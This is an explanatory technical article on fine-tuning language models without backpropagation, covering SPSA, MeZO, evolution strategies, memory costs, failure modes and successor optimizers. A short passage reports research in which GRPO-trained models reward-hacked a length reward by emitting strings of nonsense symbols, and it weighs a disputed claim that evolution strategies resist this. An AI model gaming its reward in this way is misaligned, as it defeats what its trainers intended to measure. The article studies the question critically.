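# Zeroth-order and evolution-strategy fine-tuning of large language models

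## What it means to fine-tune a language model without backpropagation

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further so that it does a particular job better. Almost everyone does it with backpropagation, which works out how each of the model's internal numbers, called parameters, contributed to an error, so that an optimizer can correct all of them at once. Zeroth-order methods instead change the parameters slightly at random, run the model, measure how well it did, and move the parameters toward the changes that helped. Evolution strategies (ES) are zeroth-order methods that try a population of random changes before each move. Both ideas are decades old. Classical theory predicted that they would be impractically slow on models with billions of parameters, but experiments since 2023 have put that prediction in doubt.

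### What backpropagation computes and what it has to store

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers in its matrices, and θ stands for the full list of weights. A loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did on some examples. The usual loss for text is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one hundredth.

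The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), has one entry for each weight in θ, giving the rate at which the loss rises when that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from θ therefore lowers the loss, and training consists of repeating that step.

Backpropagation finds the gradient in two passes. In the forward pass, the text goes through the model layer by layer, and each layer produces intermediate values called activations. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss back to the first layer. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W to get y = Wx, the derivative of the loss with respect to W is the derivative with respect to y multiplied by xᵀ. Training therefore has to keep x in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer, whereas inference can discard it almost immediately. The gradient takes up one number per weight,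 and Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two more: a running average of the gradient and a running average of its square. Not counting activations, training with Adam holds four numbers per weight, compared with one for inference. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, measured training memory at up to twelve times that of inference. Tuning only a small set of added weights saves less memory than one might hope, because those weights sit throughout the model and the backward pass still needs many of the activations.

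Backpropagation also requires every step from the weights to the final number to be differentiable. Cross-entropy meets this requirement, but the share of questions a model answers correctly does not, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that share unchanged and occasionally makes it jump.

### Training on a loss and training on a reward

In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies the right answer, and every token of it yields a correction. In training on a reward, the model gets only a prompt and writes a complete answer, which is then scored, perhaps by a second model trained on human preferences or by a program that checks the arithmetic. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that supervised tuning teaches the model a specific response token by token, while preference training teaches it which whole responses are better and which to avoid.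 A single score for the whole answer is called an outcome reward when it is the only feedback.

The chain of derivatives breaks here because picking a token is a discrete choice and the checker may be any program. Policy-gradient methods get around this by sampling answers from the model and raising the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. The log-probability is differentiable and the reward enters only as a multiplier, so the standard reinforcement-learning methods still run backpropagation and need the extra memory it requires. ES is usually compared with two of these methods, PPO and GRPO.

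Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token (in their setting, each action), PPO computes the ratio r of its probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated the sample. It then maximizes min(rA, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)A), where A is the advantage and ε is a small number. With ε = 0.2, the gradient for a good token drops to zero once the token has become more than 20% more likely, and the gradient for a bad token does so once it has become more than 20% less likely. This clipping makes it reasonably safe to take several steps on one batch of samples, which otherwise tends to wreck the model. On seven robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the average was −0.39 without clipping and 0.82 with ε = 0.2. To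 estimate A on a language model, PPO trains a value model, typically about as large as the model under training, to predict the eventual reward at each token. Language-model versions also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from a frozen reference copy. The penalty is a coefficient β times an estimate of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's.

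GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question, scores each one, and sets an answer's advantage to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the answer receives that advantage. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. By Lambert's count, it needs two sets of model weights in memory, while PPO needs three. The original training run sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04. If all the answers in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for that reason, but this also reduces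 the weight of a rare correct answer to a hard question, which may be the signal one wants.

### Measuring a slope instead of computing it

Zeroth-order methods rest on a piece of elementary calculus. Draw a random direction z, a list as long as θ whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Choose a small noise scale σ. Run the model with its weights at θ+σz, run it again at θ−σz, and compare the two losses:

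$$\frac{L(\theta+\sigma z)-L(\theta-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\;\approx\; z\cdot\nabla L(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the directional derivative, the slope of the loss along z. The left-hand side needs two forward passes and no backward pass. Suppose σ is 0.001 and the two losses are 2.301 and 2.299. The slope is then 1, so moving along z raises the loss. The update therefore steps the opposite way, adding −α times the slope times z to θ, where α is the step size. This method is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA).

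The slope multiplied by z estimates the gradient. Averaged over many draws of z, this estimate approaches the gradient, up to an error that vanishes as σ shrinks. An estimate from a single draw is nearly all noise, because in a model with a billion weights, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is typically around 0.00003. This is why classical theory gives the pessimistic result that the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of weights.

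*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that the number of weights determines how hard the problem is. Duplicating every input feature in a linear regression doubles the number of weights without making the problem harder. On this view, the relevant quantity is the intrinsic dimension of the task, which in a pretrained model could be far smaller than the number of weights. The regression example shows only that the two can differ, not that they do in any given language model.

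Averaging over Gaussian perturbations also changes the objective from the score of the model at θ to the average score of models scattered around θ, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a Gaussian-blurred version of the original objective. Blurring gives a slope to objectives that have none. For example, suppose a model has one weight, and its reward is 0 when the weight is negative and 1 when it is positive. The true slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The blurred reward is the share of perturbed copies whose weight is positive, which rises smoothly as the original weight increases. With the weight at −σ, about 16% of the copies succeed, and increasing the weight raises that share. At −5σ, only about one copy in 3.5 million succeeds, so in practice every copy scores zero and there is no slope to estimate. Smoothing removes the need for derivatives, but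 some perturbed models still have to score higher than others.

Policy gradient methods also smooth the reward, but they do so by sampling each token at random. A zeroth-order method instead adds random noise to the weights, so a single draw of noise can apply to a whole answer.

### Two families with a blurred border

Researchers have mostly used these techniques in two ways. The first follows MeZO, the method of Malladi and colleagues, which runs SPSA in place so that fine-tuning needs roughly as much memory as inference. A MeZO-type method usually draws one random direction per step, measures a supervised loss on a small batch at two points along it, and updates the weights in that direction or its opposite. It takes many noisy steps, each requiring little compute.

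ES instead scores N perturbed models, usually on a reward, and adds up their perturbations weighted by score. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method to fine-tune every weight in models with billions of parameters, with a population of only 30. Each perturbed model generated its answers greedily, always choosing the most likely token, so that differences in reward came from the weights rather than from random sampling.

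In practice, SPSA methods such as MeZO and evolution strategies (ES) differ in task and budget. SPSA methods use two evaluations per update to lower a supervised loss, while ES uses dozens, and sometimes far more, to raise a score for whole answers. Neither the number of directions nor the kind of objective strictly separates them, however. An ES population of two can be an antithetic pair, which takes the same direction z once forward and once backward. The weighted sum is then R(θ+σz)·z − R(θ−σz)·z, the difference of the two scores times z. This is the SPSA estimate up to a constant, with the sign reversed because ES raises a reward where SPSA lowers a loss. Salimans and colleagues state that their Gaussian estimator is also called SPSA and zero-order gradient estimation. MeZO can also average several directions per step, and Malladi and colleagues used it to maximize accuracy directly,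 which backpropagation cannot do.

ES needs no derivatives, which makes it convenient for training on a score computed from several outputs, but it is not the only method that can do so. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used ES to train on a score that relates the model's answer to a direct question to its answer to a "meta" question, on the ground that backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across the two contexts. Backpropagation cannot differentiate through the comparison itself, but a policy gradient could use the same joint score as its reward and assign it to the tokens of both answers. Whether ES works better on such tasks has to be tested by experiment.

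### From SPSA to billion-weight models

Spall published SPSA in 1992. His version used the inverse of each random number, which ruled out Gaussian noise, and the Gaussian version became standard later. Evolution strategies date back to work by Rechenberg and Schwefel in the 1970s. Salimans and colleagues applied them to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, running the evaluations on up to 1,440 parallel workers. Their policies were far smaller than today's language models. In 2023, MeZO fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion weights.

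The paper by Qiu and colleagues appeared in September 2025, was revised in February 2026, and was accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, November 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that builds each perturbation from thin matrices so that a GPU can evaluate very large populations quickly. *Beyond the Best Guess* (August 2026) compares models trained with ES and with reinforcement learning by whether any of several sampled answers solves a problem.

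### Two disputed claims, and two meanings of "seed"

Besides accuracy, Qiu and colleagues claimed two behavioral advantages for ES, both of which are disputed. The abstract on the ICML page for *Evolution Strategies at Scale* lists them as "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking, and improved training stability".

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through behavior the reward was not meant to favor. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers, GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes produced brief strings of nonsense symbols. They did not see this with ES, which had no KL penalty. They attribute the difference to ES's smoothed objective, which averages reward over models with slightly different weights, so a trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights gains little. They also suggest that models tuned with ES are less likely to lose the base model's ethical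 guardrails. This argument is incomplete because a hack that survives small changes to the weights also raises the average, and how many hacks do so is an empirical question.

The second claim is that repeated ES runs end up closer together than repeated GRPO runs. The evidence comes from runs with different random seeds, but papers on these methods use "seed" in two senses.

A **noise seed** is the number from which a random generator rebuilds one perturbation. A perturbation is as large as the model, so storing only its seed saves a great deal of memory, and parallel workers that have one another's seeds need to exchange only scores. A **run seed** fixes the randomness of a whole training run. A run with a population of 30 and 1,000 updates uses 30,000 noise seeds but only one run seed. Only new run seeds can test whether a second run would end in the same place, and Qiu and colleagues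 used four for each configuration.

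## Running one zeroth-order step in the memory of inference

SPSA uses the same random direction z several times in each step, and storing z takes a lot of memory. *QuZO* (2025) puts one stored direction at about 1.63 GB for RoBERTa-large, a small language model. For a model with 13 billion 16-bit weights, z would take 26 GB, as much as the model itself. MeZO stores only the random seed and regenerates z each time z is needed.

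### One step

A step starts with a batch of training examples and a fresh noise seed s. The program resets its random generator to s, goes through the weights in order and adds σ times a new Gaussian number to each. Memory now holds θ+σz and no copy of θ. After a forward pass, the program resets the generator to s again, which yields the same numbers in the same order, and subtracts 2σz. The weights are now at θ−σz for the second forward pass. The program then generates z a third time to restore θ and a fourth time to compute the update.

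```
for each step:
    draw a batch and a noise seed s
    add_noise(θ, +σ, s)               # now at θ + σz
    loss_plus  = L(θ, batch)
    add_noise(θ, −2σ, s)              # now at θ − σz
    loss_minus = L(θ, batch)
    add_noise(θ, +σ, s)               # back at θ
    slope = (loss_plus − loss_minus) / (2σ)
    add_noise(θ, −α · slope, s)       # the update

add_noise(θ, c, s):
    reset the random generator to s
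    for each weight w in θ:
        draw z from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1
        w = w + c · z
```

The last call takes the SPSA step against the gradient estimate:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(\theta+\sigma z)-L(\theta-\sigma z)}{2\sigma}\,z$$

Both losses must be computed on the same batch, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) turned off. Otherwise, part of the difference between them comes from the examples or the dropout. With σ = 0.001, the program divides that difference by 0.002, so a 0.01 error in the difference becomes an error of 5 in the slope.

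Perturbing weights one at a time is slow on a GPU, so in practice Malladi and colleagues perturb a whole matrix at once. This requires temporary memory the size of the largest matrix, which is 0.86 GB in a model with 66 billion weights.

### Two directions worked by hand

Take a model with two weights and the loss L = θ₁² + 3θ₂². At (1, 1) the loss is 4 and the gradient is (2, 6). Let σ be 0.1.

With z = (1, −1), the two points are (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), and the losses there are 3.64 and 4.44. The slope is (3.64 − 4.44)/0.2 = −4, so the estimate is −4 × (1, −1) = (−4, 4). With z = (1, 1), the losses are 4.84 and 3.24, the slope is 8, and the estimate is (8, 8). The mean of the two estimates is (2, 6), exactly the gradient. But for θ₁, the first estimate has the wrong sign and the second is four times too large.

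Entries of ±1 keep the arithmetic short, and they are also an alternative to Gaussian noise. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) compares them with other perturbations for fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion weights. The other two sign patterns, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), repeat the same two estimates, so the mean over all four patterns is still the gradient.

The first entry of the estimate equals z₁(2z₁ + 6z₂), or 2 + 6z₁z₂. The 2 is the right answer, and 6z₁z₂ is error from the other weight, positive half the time and negative the other half. In a language model, billions of other weights add error to every entry. Malladi and colleagues show that for d weights and directions of fixed length √d, the squared length of a single estimate averages d times that of the gradient. Here d is 2, and the estimates' squared lengths, 32 and 128, average 80, twice the gradient's 40.

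A single bad estimate is still useful. With α = 0.05, a step against (−4, 4) moves the weights to (1.2, 0.8) and lowers the loss to 3.36, even though θ₁ moves in the wrong direction. More generally, when σ is small, the estimate is (z·∇L)z, and its dot product with the gradient is (z·∇L)², which cannot be negative. A small enough step against the estimate therefore does not raise the loss on the batch that produced it.

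The difficulty is that the step must be small enough. With α = 0.25, a step against the exact gradient cuts the loss from 4 to 1, while a step against the estimate (8, 8) lands on (−1, −1), where the loss is 4 again. MeZO therefore needs much smaller steps than backpropagation. They don't have to be billions of times smaller, which Malladi and colleagues attribute to the loss curving strongly in only a few directions.

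### Bytes per weight on a 13-billion-weight model

The "up to 12 times" saving comes from a comparison on OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion weights. Malladi and colleagues used texts averaging 400 tokens, with one example per GPU, and measured peak memory with Nvidia's monitoring tool. Inference and MeZO each used 26 GB, while full fine-tuning with Adam used 316 GB, or 12 times as much. Prefix tuning, which trains a few added vectors at each layer and freezes the rest, used 158 GB. LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to frozen weights, used about the same amount as prefix tuning.

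The table sets those readings beside what simple arithmetic gives when it leaves out activations.

| Method | Bytes per weight | Total for 13 billion weights | Measured peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 16-bit | 2 | 26 GB | 26 GB |
| MeZO, 16-bit | 2 | 26 GB | 26 GB |
| Zeroth-order step with z stored | 4 | 52 GB | – |
| LoRA with Adam, 16-bit base | 2, plus the adapter | 26 GB | about 158 GB |
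| Full Adam, 32-bit | 16 | 208 GB | 316 GB |
| Full Adam with gradient checkpointing | 16 | 208 GB | – |

Full Adam uses 16 bytes per weight because it stores four 32-bit numbers for each one. LoRA at the rank Malladi and colleagues used adds roughly 6.6 million weights to this model, which take up about 0.1 GB even at 16 bytes each. Nearly all the other memory LoRA needs beyond inference should therefore be for activations.

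But activations account for only a small part of the 132 GB gap between prefix tuning and inference. A formula in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives about 4 GB for one 400-token text on a 16-bit model of this shape. Longer texts in the dataset would need more, but hardly 132 GB.

The measurement method is a more likely explanation. The 316 GB reading comes from four GPUs with 320 GB in total, and the 158 GB reading from two GPUs with 160 GB. Nvidia's tool counts all the memory the training software has reserved, whether or not it is in use. The same experiments on smaller models fitted on one GPU with room to spare, and their ratios are lower. At 2.7 billion weights, Adam took 55 GB against 7 GB, a factor of about 8. At 6.7 billion, prefix tuning took 46 GB against 14 GB, a factor of 3.3, and scaling the 46 GB up to 13 billion weights gives about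 90 GB. So the factors of 12 and 6 reflect how much memory the runs reserved and probably overstate how much they needed.

The memory comparison depends on the baseline, in which Malladi and colleagues left gradient checkpointing off. With checkpointing on, the program divides the layers into segments, keeps activations only at the boundaries, and recomputes the rest one segment at a time during the backward pass. For n layers in k segments, it holds roughly k + n/k layers' worth of activations. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) explains that this sum is smallest at k = √n. For OPT-13B's 40 layers, that means holding about 13 layers' worth instead of 40, in exchange for roughly one extra forward pass. Checkpointing can reduce LoRA's memory use a great deal, but it does not reduce the 16 bytes per weight that full fine-tuning with Adam requires.

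In-place SGD needs less memory than Adam. It updates each layer as soon as backpropagation reaches it and then discards that layer's gradient, so in 16-bit numbers it needs little more than 2 bytes per weight plus activations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Addax*. On OPT-13B, with 300-token texts and a limit of 30 GB, in-place SGD could process 2 examples at a time and MeZO 18. With a 40 GB GPU, in-place SGD ran out of memory on three of nine tasks. MeZO's advantage over in-place SGD is that it can handle longer texts and larger batches, which a user with short texts may not need.

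As batches grow, activations come to use the most memory. On RoBERTa-large with 16 examples, Malladi and colleagues measured 0.33 GB beyond the weights for inference and 24 GB for backpropagation. They also measured 0.83 GB beyond the weights for forward-mode differentiation, which computes z·∇L exactly in a single pass without σ. But this method has to keep z on the GPU, which brings back the doubling of memory that MeZO avoids.

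"The memory of inference" also refers to the memory needed for inference on the same batch. *Zeroth-Order Riemannian Optimization on Fixed-Rank Manifolds for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 39.6 GB for MeZO when training OPT-13B on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset.

### Scores without a gradient, added weights and tiny checkpoints

To train on accuracy, the program replaces the loss with the share of wrong answers. Malladi and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa-large. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, training on accuracy gave 92.7%, against 93.3% with cross-entropy. On TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types, it gave only 68.6%, against 94.3% with cross-entropy, though the untrained model scored 32.0%. On SQuAD, OPT-13B reached an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the right answer) of 78.5 when trained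 on F1 and 84.7 when trained on cross-entropy.

Much of the performance loss probably occurs because accuracy is a coarse measure. On a batch of 64 examples, it moves in steps of 1/64. If the two perturbed models get the same number right, the slope is zero and the step leaves the weights unchanged. If they differ by one answer, the slope jumps to 7.8 at σ = 0.001. Cross-entropy changes with every small shift in confidence, so it is the better objective when it is available.

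The same loop also works on any subset of the weights, including a LoRA adapter or a prefix. This saves no memory, because MeZO on the full model already needs only as much as inference, and Malladi and colleagues found that training was not noticeably faster either. The advantage is that the base model stays unchanged. Each variant needs its own settings. For the OPT models, they used σ = 0.001 on the full weights, 0.01 with LoRA and 0.1 with a prefix, and step sizes for the prefix were around 10,000 times those for the full weights. Prefix tuning was also unstable unless the prefix started from the activations of real words.

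Checkpoints are much smaller because each update is a known multiple of a direction that a seed can regenerate. One master seed and one slope per step are enough to rebuild the tuned model from the original. At 2 bytes per slope, a 20,000-step run takes 40 KB, even for a model with 66 billion weights, while a LoRA checkpoint for the same model takes 38 MB. The rebuild needs no training data or forward passes, and Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that it can stop at any point along the run. A full rebuild still has to generate 20,000 full-length directions, and the random generator must produce the same numbers on the new machine as on the original.

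### How a step goes wrong

Several common failures come from rounding. A 16-bit weight near 0.02, a typical size, can change only in increments of about 0.000015 in fp16 and 0.00012 in bf16, which trades precision for range. With σ = 0.00001, rounding erases nearly every perturbation in bf16 and more than half in fp16. A slope that is exactly zero or takes only a few values is a sign of this problem. A 16-bit loss produces the same sign, since 2.301 and 2.299 round to the same number in bf16, so the program should compute the loss in 32 bits.

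Rounding can also erase the update even when the slopes look normal. With α = 10⁻⁷ and a slope of 10, the typical update is 10⁻⁶, which is too small to change a weight of 0.02 in either format. Counting the weights that changed after a step will reveal this. Integer weights are spaced even more coarsely and need a different kind of perturbation.

Wang and colleagues found that numerical precision strongly affected the accuracy of ZO-RGD, a relative of MeZO that keeps the total change to each matrix at a fixed low rank. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 92.6% in fp16 to 77.6% in bf16. In fp16, cutting σ from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered accuracy by only about a point.

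Raising σ to 0.01 was far worse, lowering accuracy to 69.8%. When σ is too large, the two losses are measured too far from θ to estimate the slope at θ well. An occasional third forward pass at θ reveals the problem, because both perturbed losses will usually be well above the unperturbed one.

A step size that is too high can look fine for a long time. Wang and colleagues used trial runs of 2,000 steps to choose α for Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and 10⁻⁶ did better in the trials for two of three methods. Over the full 20,000 steps, 10⁻⁷ was better by 18 to 20 points for all three, though this check used a single run seed. In more severe cases, the slope becomes NaN (not a number). This happened to ZO-RGD on SQuAD with two of five run seeds, at steps 500 and 1,500, and its F1 score fell to zero. Gautam and colleagues found MeZO itself unstable at small batch sizes,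 so a larger batch is worth trying along with a smaller α.

The weights may also fail to return to their starting values. Adding σz, subtracting 2σz and adding σz again would restore them in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 a weight of exactly 1 with σz = 0.003 goes to 1, then 0.992, then 0.996. A program that regenerates z in a different order on one of the passes does much more damage, because the noise no longer cancels and some of it stays in the weights after every step. Running a few hundred steps with α set to zero tests for both problems, because the weights and the loss should not change. Because of this rounding, rebuilding the weights from the 40-kilobyte checkpoint also gives the wrong values unless the rebuild repeats the perturbations as well as the updates.

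MeZO can also fail because the task has no suitable prompt. Malladi and colleagues used it to train RoBERTa-large with and without a prompt that turns the task into filling in a missing word, for example by following a film review with "It was" and a blank for "great" or "terrible". With 16 examples per class and 10,000 forward passes, accuracy on SST-2 was 89.6% with the prompt and 51.9% without it, where guessing would score 50%. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it was 65.1% and 34.8%, against 33% for guessing, and on TREC it was 66.7% and 19.5%, against 17%. MeZO therefore learned almost nothing without the prompts. The prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model can partly do it before fine-tuning starts. If MeZO stays near guessing while backpropagation learns from the same data, the prompt is the first thing to change.

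## Choosing among the zeroth-order optimizers

Since 2023, researchers have proposed many successors to MeZO. Most try to fix one of four weaknesses: its gradient estimates are noisy, it uses one step size for weights that need different ones, it perturbs every weight at once, and it takes thousands of steps. The reported gains are usually a few percentage points, and some shrink or vanish when plain MeZO uses a well-chosen step size or the same number of forward passes.

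### Noise from the batch and noise from the direction

MeZO's estimate is noisy partly because the batch is a small sample of the training data, and partly because z is one direction among billions. MeZO-SVRG, the method of Gautam and colleagues, reduces the noise from the batch. At regular intervals it saves a copy of the weights, θ̄, and computes an SPSA estimate g there on the whole training set. In between, each step computes the small-batch estimate ĝ at both the current weights and the saved ones:

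$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\alpha\,[\,\hat g(\theta)-\hat g(\bar\theta)+g\,]$$

Unusually hard examples in a batch distort both small-batch estimates. If both estimates use the same perturbation direction, the distortion largely cancels as long as θ is still close to θ̄.

Each of these steps takes four forward passes on the small batch, and each refresh of g takes two over the whole training set or a large sample of it. The program stores θ, θ̄ and g, so it uses three times as much memory for weights as MeZO. It could reduce this to twice as much by storing only θ and θ̄, because g is a single slope times a single direction that can be regenerated from a seed. Because g covers only one direction, it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of direction.

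Gautam and colleagues compared MeZO and MeZO-SVRG without prompts, giving each the same total number of forward passes per example. On SST-2, MeZO-SVRG raised accuracy from 56% to 84% with RoBERTa-large. The gains were smaller with larger models, from 61% to 65% with OPT-2.7B and from 74% to 77% with OPT-6.7B. But when Malladi and colleagues added a prompt, plain MeZO reached 89.6% on SST-2 with RoBERTa-large. Writing a prompt therefore seems to help more than variance reduction, and it doesn't require the extra copies of the weights that variance reduction does.

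Averaging n directions per step reduces the other kind of noise. It costs 2n forward passes and no memory, but a short calculation suggests that it gains nothing per pass. Suppose the loss has the same curvature c in every direction and n is far smaller than the number of weights d. The average change in the loss from one step is then about

$$-\alpha\|\nabla L\|^2+\frac{\alpha^2 c\,d}{2n}\|\nabla L\|^2$$

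The best step size is n/(cd), which lowers the loss by n‖∇L‖²/(2cd). Doubling n doubles both the progress per step and the computation. Gautam and colleagues likewise saw no benefit from averaging, though it can still save time when many GPUs run the passes in parallel.

One-sided estimates compare each L(θ+σz) with the same unperturbed L(θ), so n directions need n+1 passes instead of the 2n that two-sided estimates need. But curvature no longer cancels out of the slope, which adds an error proportional to σ. *FZOO* (2025) uses batches of one-sided estimates and reports convergence in far fewer steps than MeZO. Each of its steps contains more passes, however, so comparing step counts is not very informative.

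### Uneven curvature: HiZOO

In the earlier example, the loss θ₁² + 3θ₂² curves three times as strongly along θ₂ as along θ₁. A step size that is safe for θ₂ is therefore needlessly small for θ₁. HiZOO, a 2024 method, estimates each weight's curvature from a third forward pass at the unperturbed weights. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, give the estimator, which for weight i is

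$$\hat h_i=\frac{z_i^2}{2}\cdot\frac{L(\theta+\sigma z)-2L(\theta)+L(\theta-\sigma z)}{\sigma^2}$$

HiZOO keeps a running average of these values and takes smaller steps where the curvature is high. The average doubles the memory for weights.

The estimator leaves out a correction term, so with Gaussian directions, ĥᵢ averages to the true curvature of weight i plus half the sum of the curvatures of all the weights. In the example, the true curvatures are 2 and 6, but the estimates average 6 and 10. With billions of weights, this shared sum can be much larger than the differences in curvature that HiZOO relies on.

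*AdaMeZO* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2026) compares HiZOO with MeZO. On OPT-1.3B, HiZOO averaged 61.7 over eleven tasks and MeZO 61.4, but HiZOO used three passes per step instead of two and 1.5 times the total memory. On LLaMA-3B, HiZOO averaged 65.9 on nine classification and multiple-choice tasks, compared with 63.3 for MeZO. But its F1 score on SQuAD was 18.5, down from 47.3 before fine-tuning, which looks more like a failed run than a weak optimizer. *Harmony in Divergence* (2025) reports several bugs in HiZOO's released code, including overflows in the curvature calculation, so comparisons with HiZOO are weak evidence either way.

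### How AdaMeZO avoids storing Adam's averages

Adam moves each weight in proportion to m/√v, where m and v are its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. Storing both would triple the memory MeZO uses for weights. AdaMeZO avoids this by rebuilding approximate versions of m and v from the seeds and slopes of the last ten steps. This works because each past gradient estimate is a slope times a direction, and the seed regenerates the direction.

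Rebuilding m alone is easy, because the program can add its ten terms to the weights one at a time. This doesn't work once v is included, because each weight's step has to be divided by a number that depends on all ten directions. AdaMeZO therefore works on one block of weights at a time, such as a layer. It regenerates that block's part of all ten directions, builds m and v in two small buffers, updates the block, and reuses the buffers for the next one.

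Reseeding a random generator restarts its sequence from the beginning, but the second layer uses numbers from further along. So after drawing one layer's part of a direction, the program saves the generator's internal state and reloads it at the next layer. For Nvidia's default generator, the state is just three 64-bit numbers.

```
for each layer:
    m = 0;  v = 0                      # buffers the size of one layer
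    for k = 0 to 9:                    # the last ten steps, newest first
        load generator state k         # at the first layer: start from seed k
        draw z for this layer
        save generator state k
        m = m + β1^k · slope[k] · z
        v = v + β2^k · slope[k]² · z²
    layer = layer − α · c · m / √(v + ε)
```

Here c is a normalizing constant and ε prevents division by zero. With 32 equal layers, the two buffers take up about 6% as much memory as the model. On OPT-1.3B, Cai and colleagues measured a 7% increase in total memory.

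AdaMeZO needs no extra forward passes, but regenerating old directions takes time. On SST-2 with OPT-1.3B and one example per batch, a step took 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.21 for MeZO. That test regenerated directions from the last five steps. The accuracy tests used the last ten, so a step would take about 0.4 seconds if the overhead grows in proportion. With larger batches, the forward passes take longer, so the overhead is a smaller share of each step.

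Cutting the averages off after ten steps also loses information. At the settings tested (β₁ = 0.7 and β₂ = 0.9), the last ten terms carry 97% of the weight in a full running average for m, but only 65% for v.

On RoBERTa-large, AdaMeZO raised the average over six tasks from 64.8 to 66.0, and more than half of the gain came from TREC. On OPT-1.3B, it raised the average over eleven tasks from 61.4 to 63.1. Plain MeZO reached 62.3 when its step size was manually adjusted so that it traveled farther than AdaMeZO, so longer steps may explain about half of that gain. On OPT-30B, Cai and colleagues compared AdaMeZO only with HiZOO, using prefix tuning on four tasks, and AdaMeZO scored 73.2 to HiZOO's 72.1. The largest model on which they compared AdaMeZO with MeZO was OPT-13B, where AdaMeZO scored 68.0 and MeZO scored 66.7.

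AdaMeZO reportedly needed about 70% fewer forward passes than MeZO to reach MeZO's final loss. This result comes from one task, SST-2, and three models of up to 3 billion weights, with one step size listed for each model. Tripling MeZO's step size would save nearly as many passes if training remained stable.

### The case against scaling each weight separately

Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, argue that Adam-style scaling has almost nothing to work with here. Adam helps in ordinary training because some weights have much larger gradients than others. A zeroth-order estimate hides that difference. For small σ, the square of its i-th entry averages

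$$\|\nabla L\|^2+2\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

and the first term is the same for every weight. For the gradient (2, 6), the true squares are 4 and 36, a ratio of nine. The zeroth-order averages are 48 and 112, a ratio of 2.3. In a model with a billion weights, the shared term is a billion times the average squared gradient of a single weight. The values in v are then nearly equal on average, so dividing by √v mostly changes the overall step size.

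Dbouk and colleagues compared zeroth-order optimizers by training LoRA adapters on Llama-3.2 1B to summarize news articles. With tuned step sizes, plain zeroth-order descent matched zeroth-order Adam. Their alternative, MEAZO, keeps a single running average of the squared slope, v ← βv + (1−β)·slope², and updates the weights by −α·slope·z/√v. It matched zeroth-order Adam with almost no added memory and was less sensitive to the step size α than plain descent.

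This objection applies even more strongly to AdaMeZO. Its v comes from only ten directions, so most of the variation in v between weights must come from the random numbers in z. Cai and colleagues' ablation could have shown how much v contributes, but the row for m alone has the same three scores and standard deviations as a row with a different β₂, which looks like a copying error. Until someone repeats that test, MEAZO provides the simpler explanation of what adaptive scaling can do for MeZO.

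### Perturbing only the small weights

Sparse MeZO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces each perturbation z with M⊙z, the entry-by-entry product of z and a mask M that is 1 for weights below a size threshold and 0 for the rest. The large weights therefore never change. Liu, Zhu and colleagues chose to train the small weights after an experiment in which MeZO's test accuracy had started to fall. Continuing the training with only the smallest 20% of weights restored the accuracy and then improved it.

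The mask creates a memory problem. Adding noise can push a weight from just below the threshold to above it, and a mask recomputed afterward would omit that weight when the program subtracts the noise. Storing the mask and the original weights avoids this, but it raised memory on LLaMA-7B from 14.6 GB to 28.3 GB. Liu and colleagues instead leave the stored weights unchanged. As each layer runs, the program computes its mask, applies the noise to a temporary copy of its weights, and discards both, which brings memory back to 14.6 GB.

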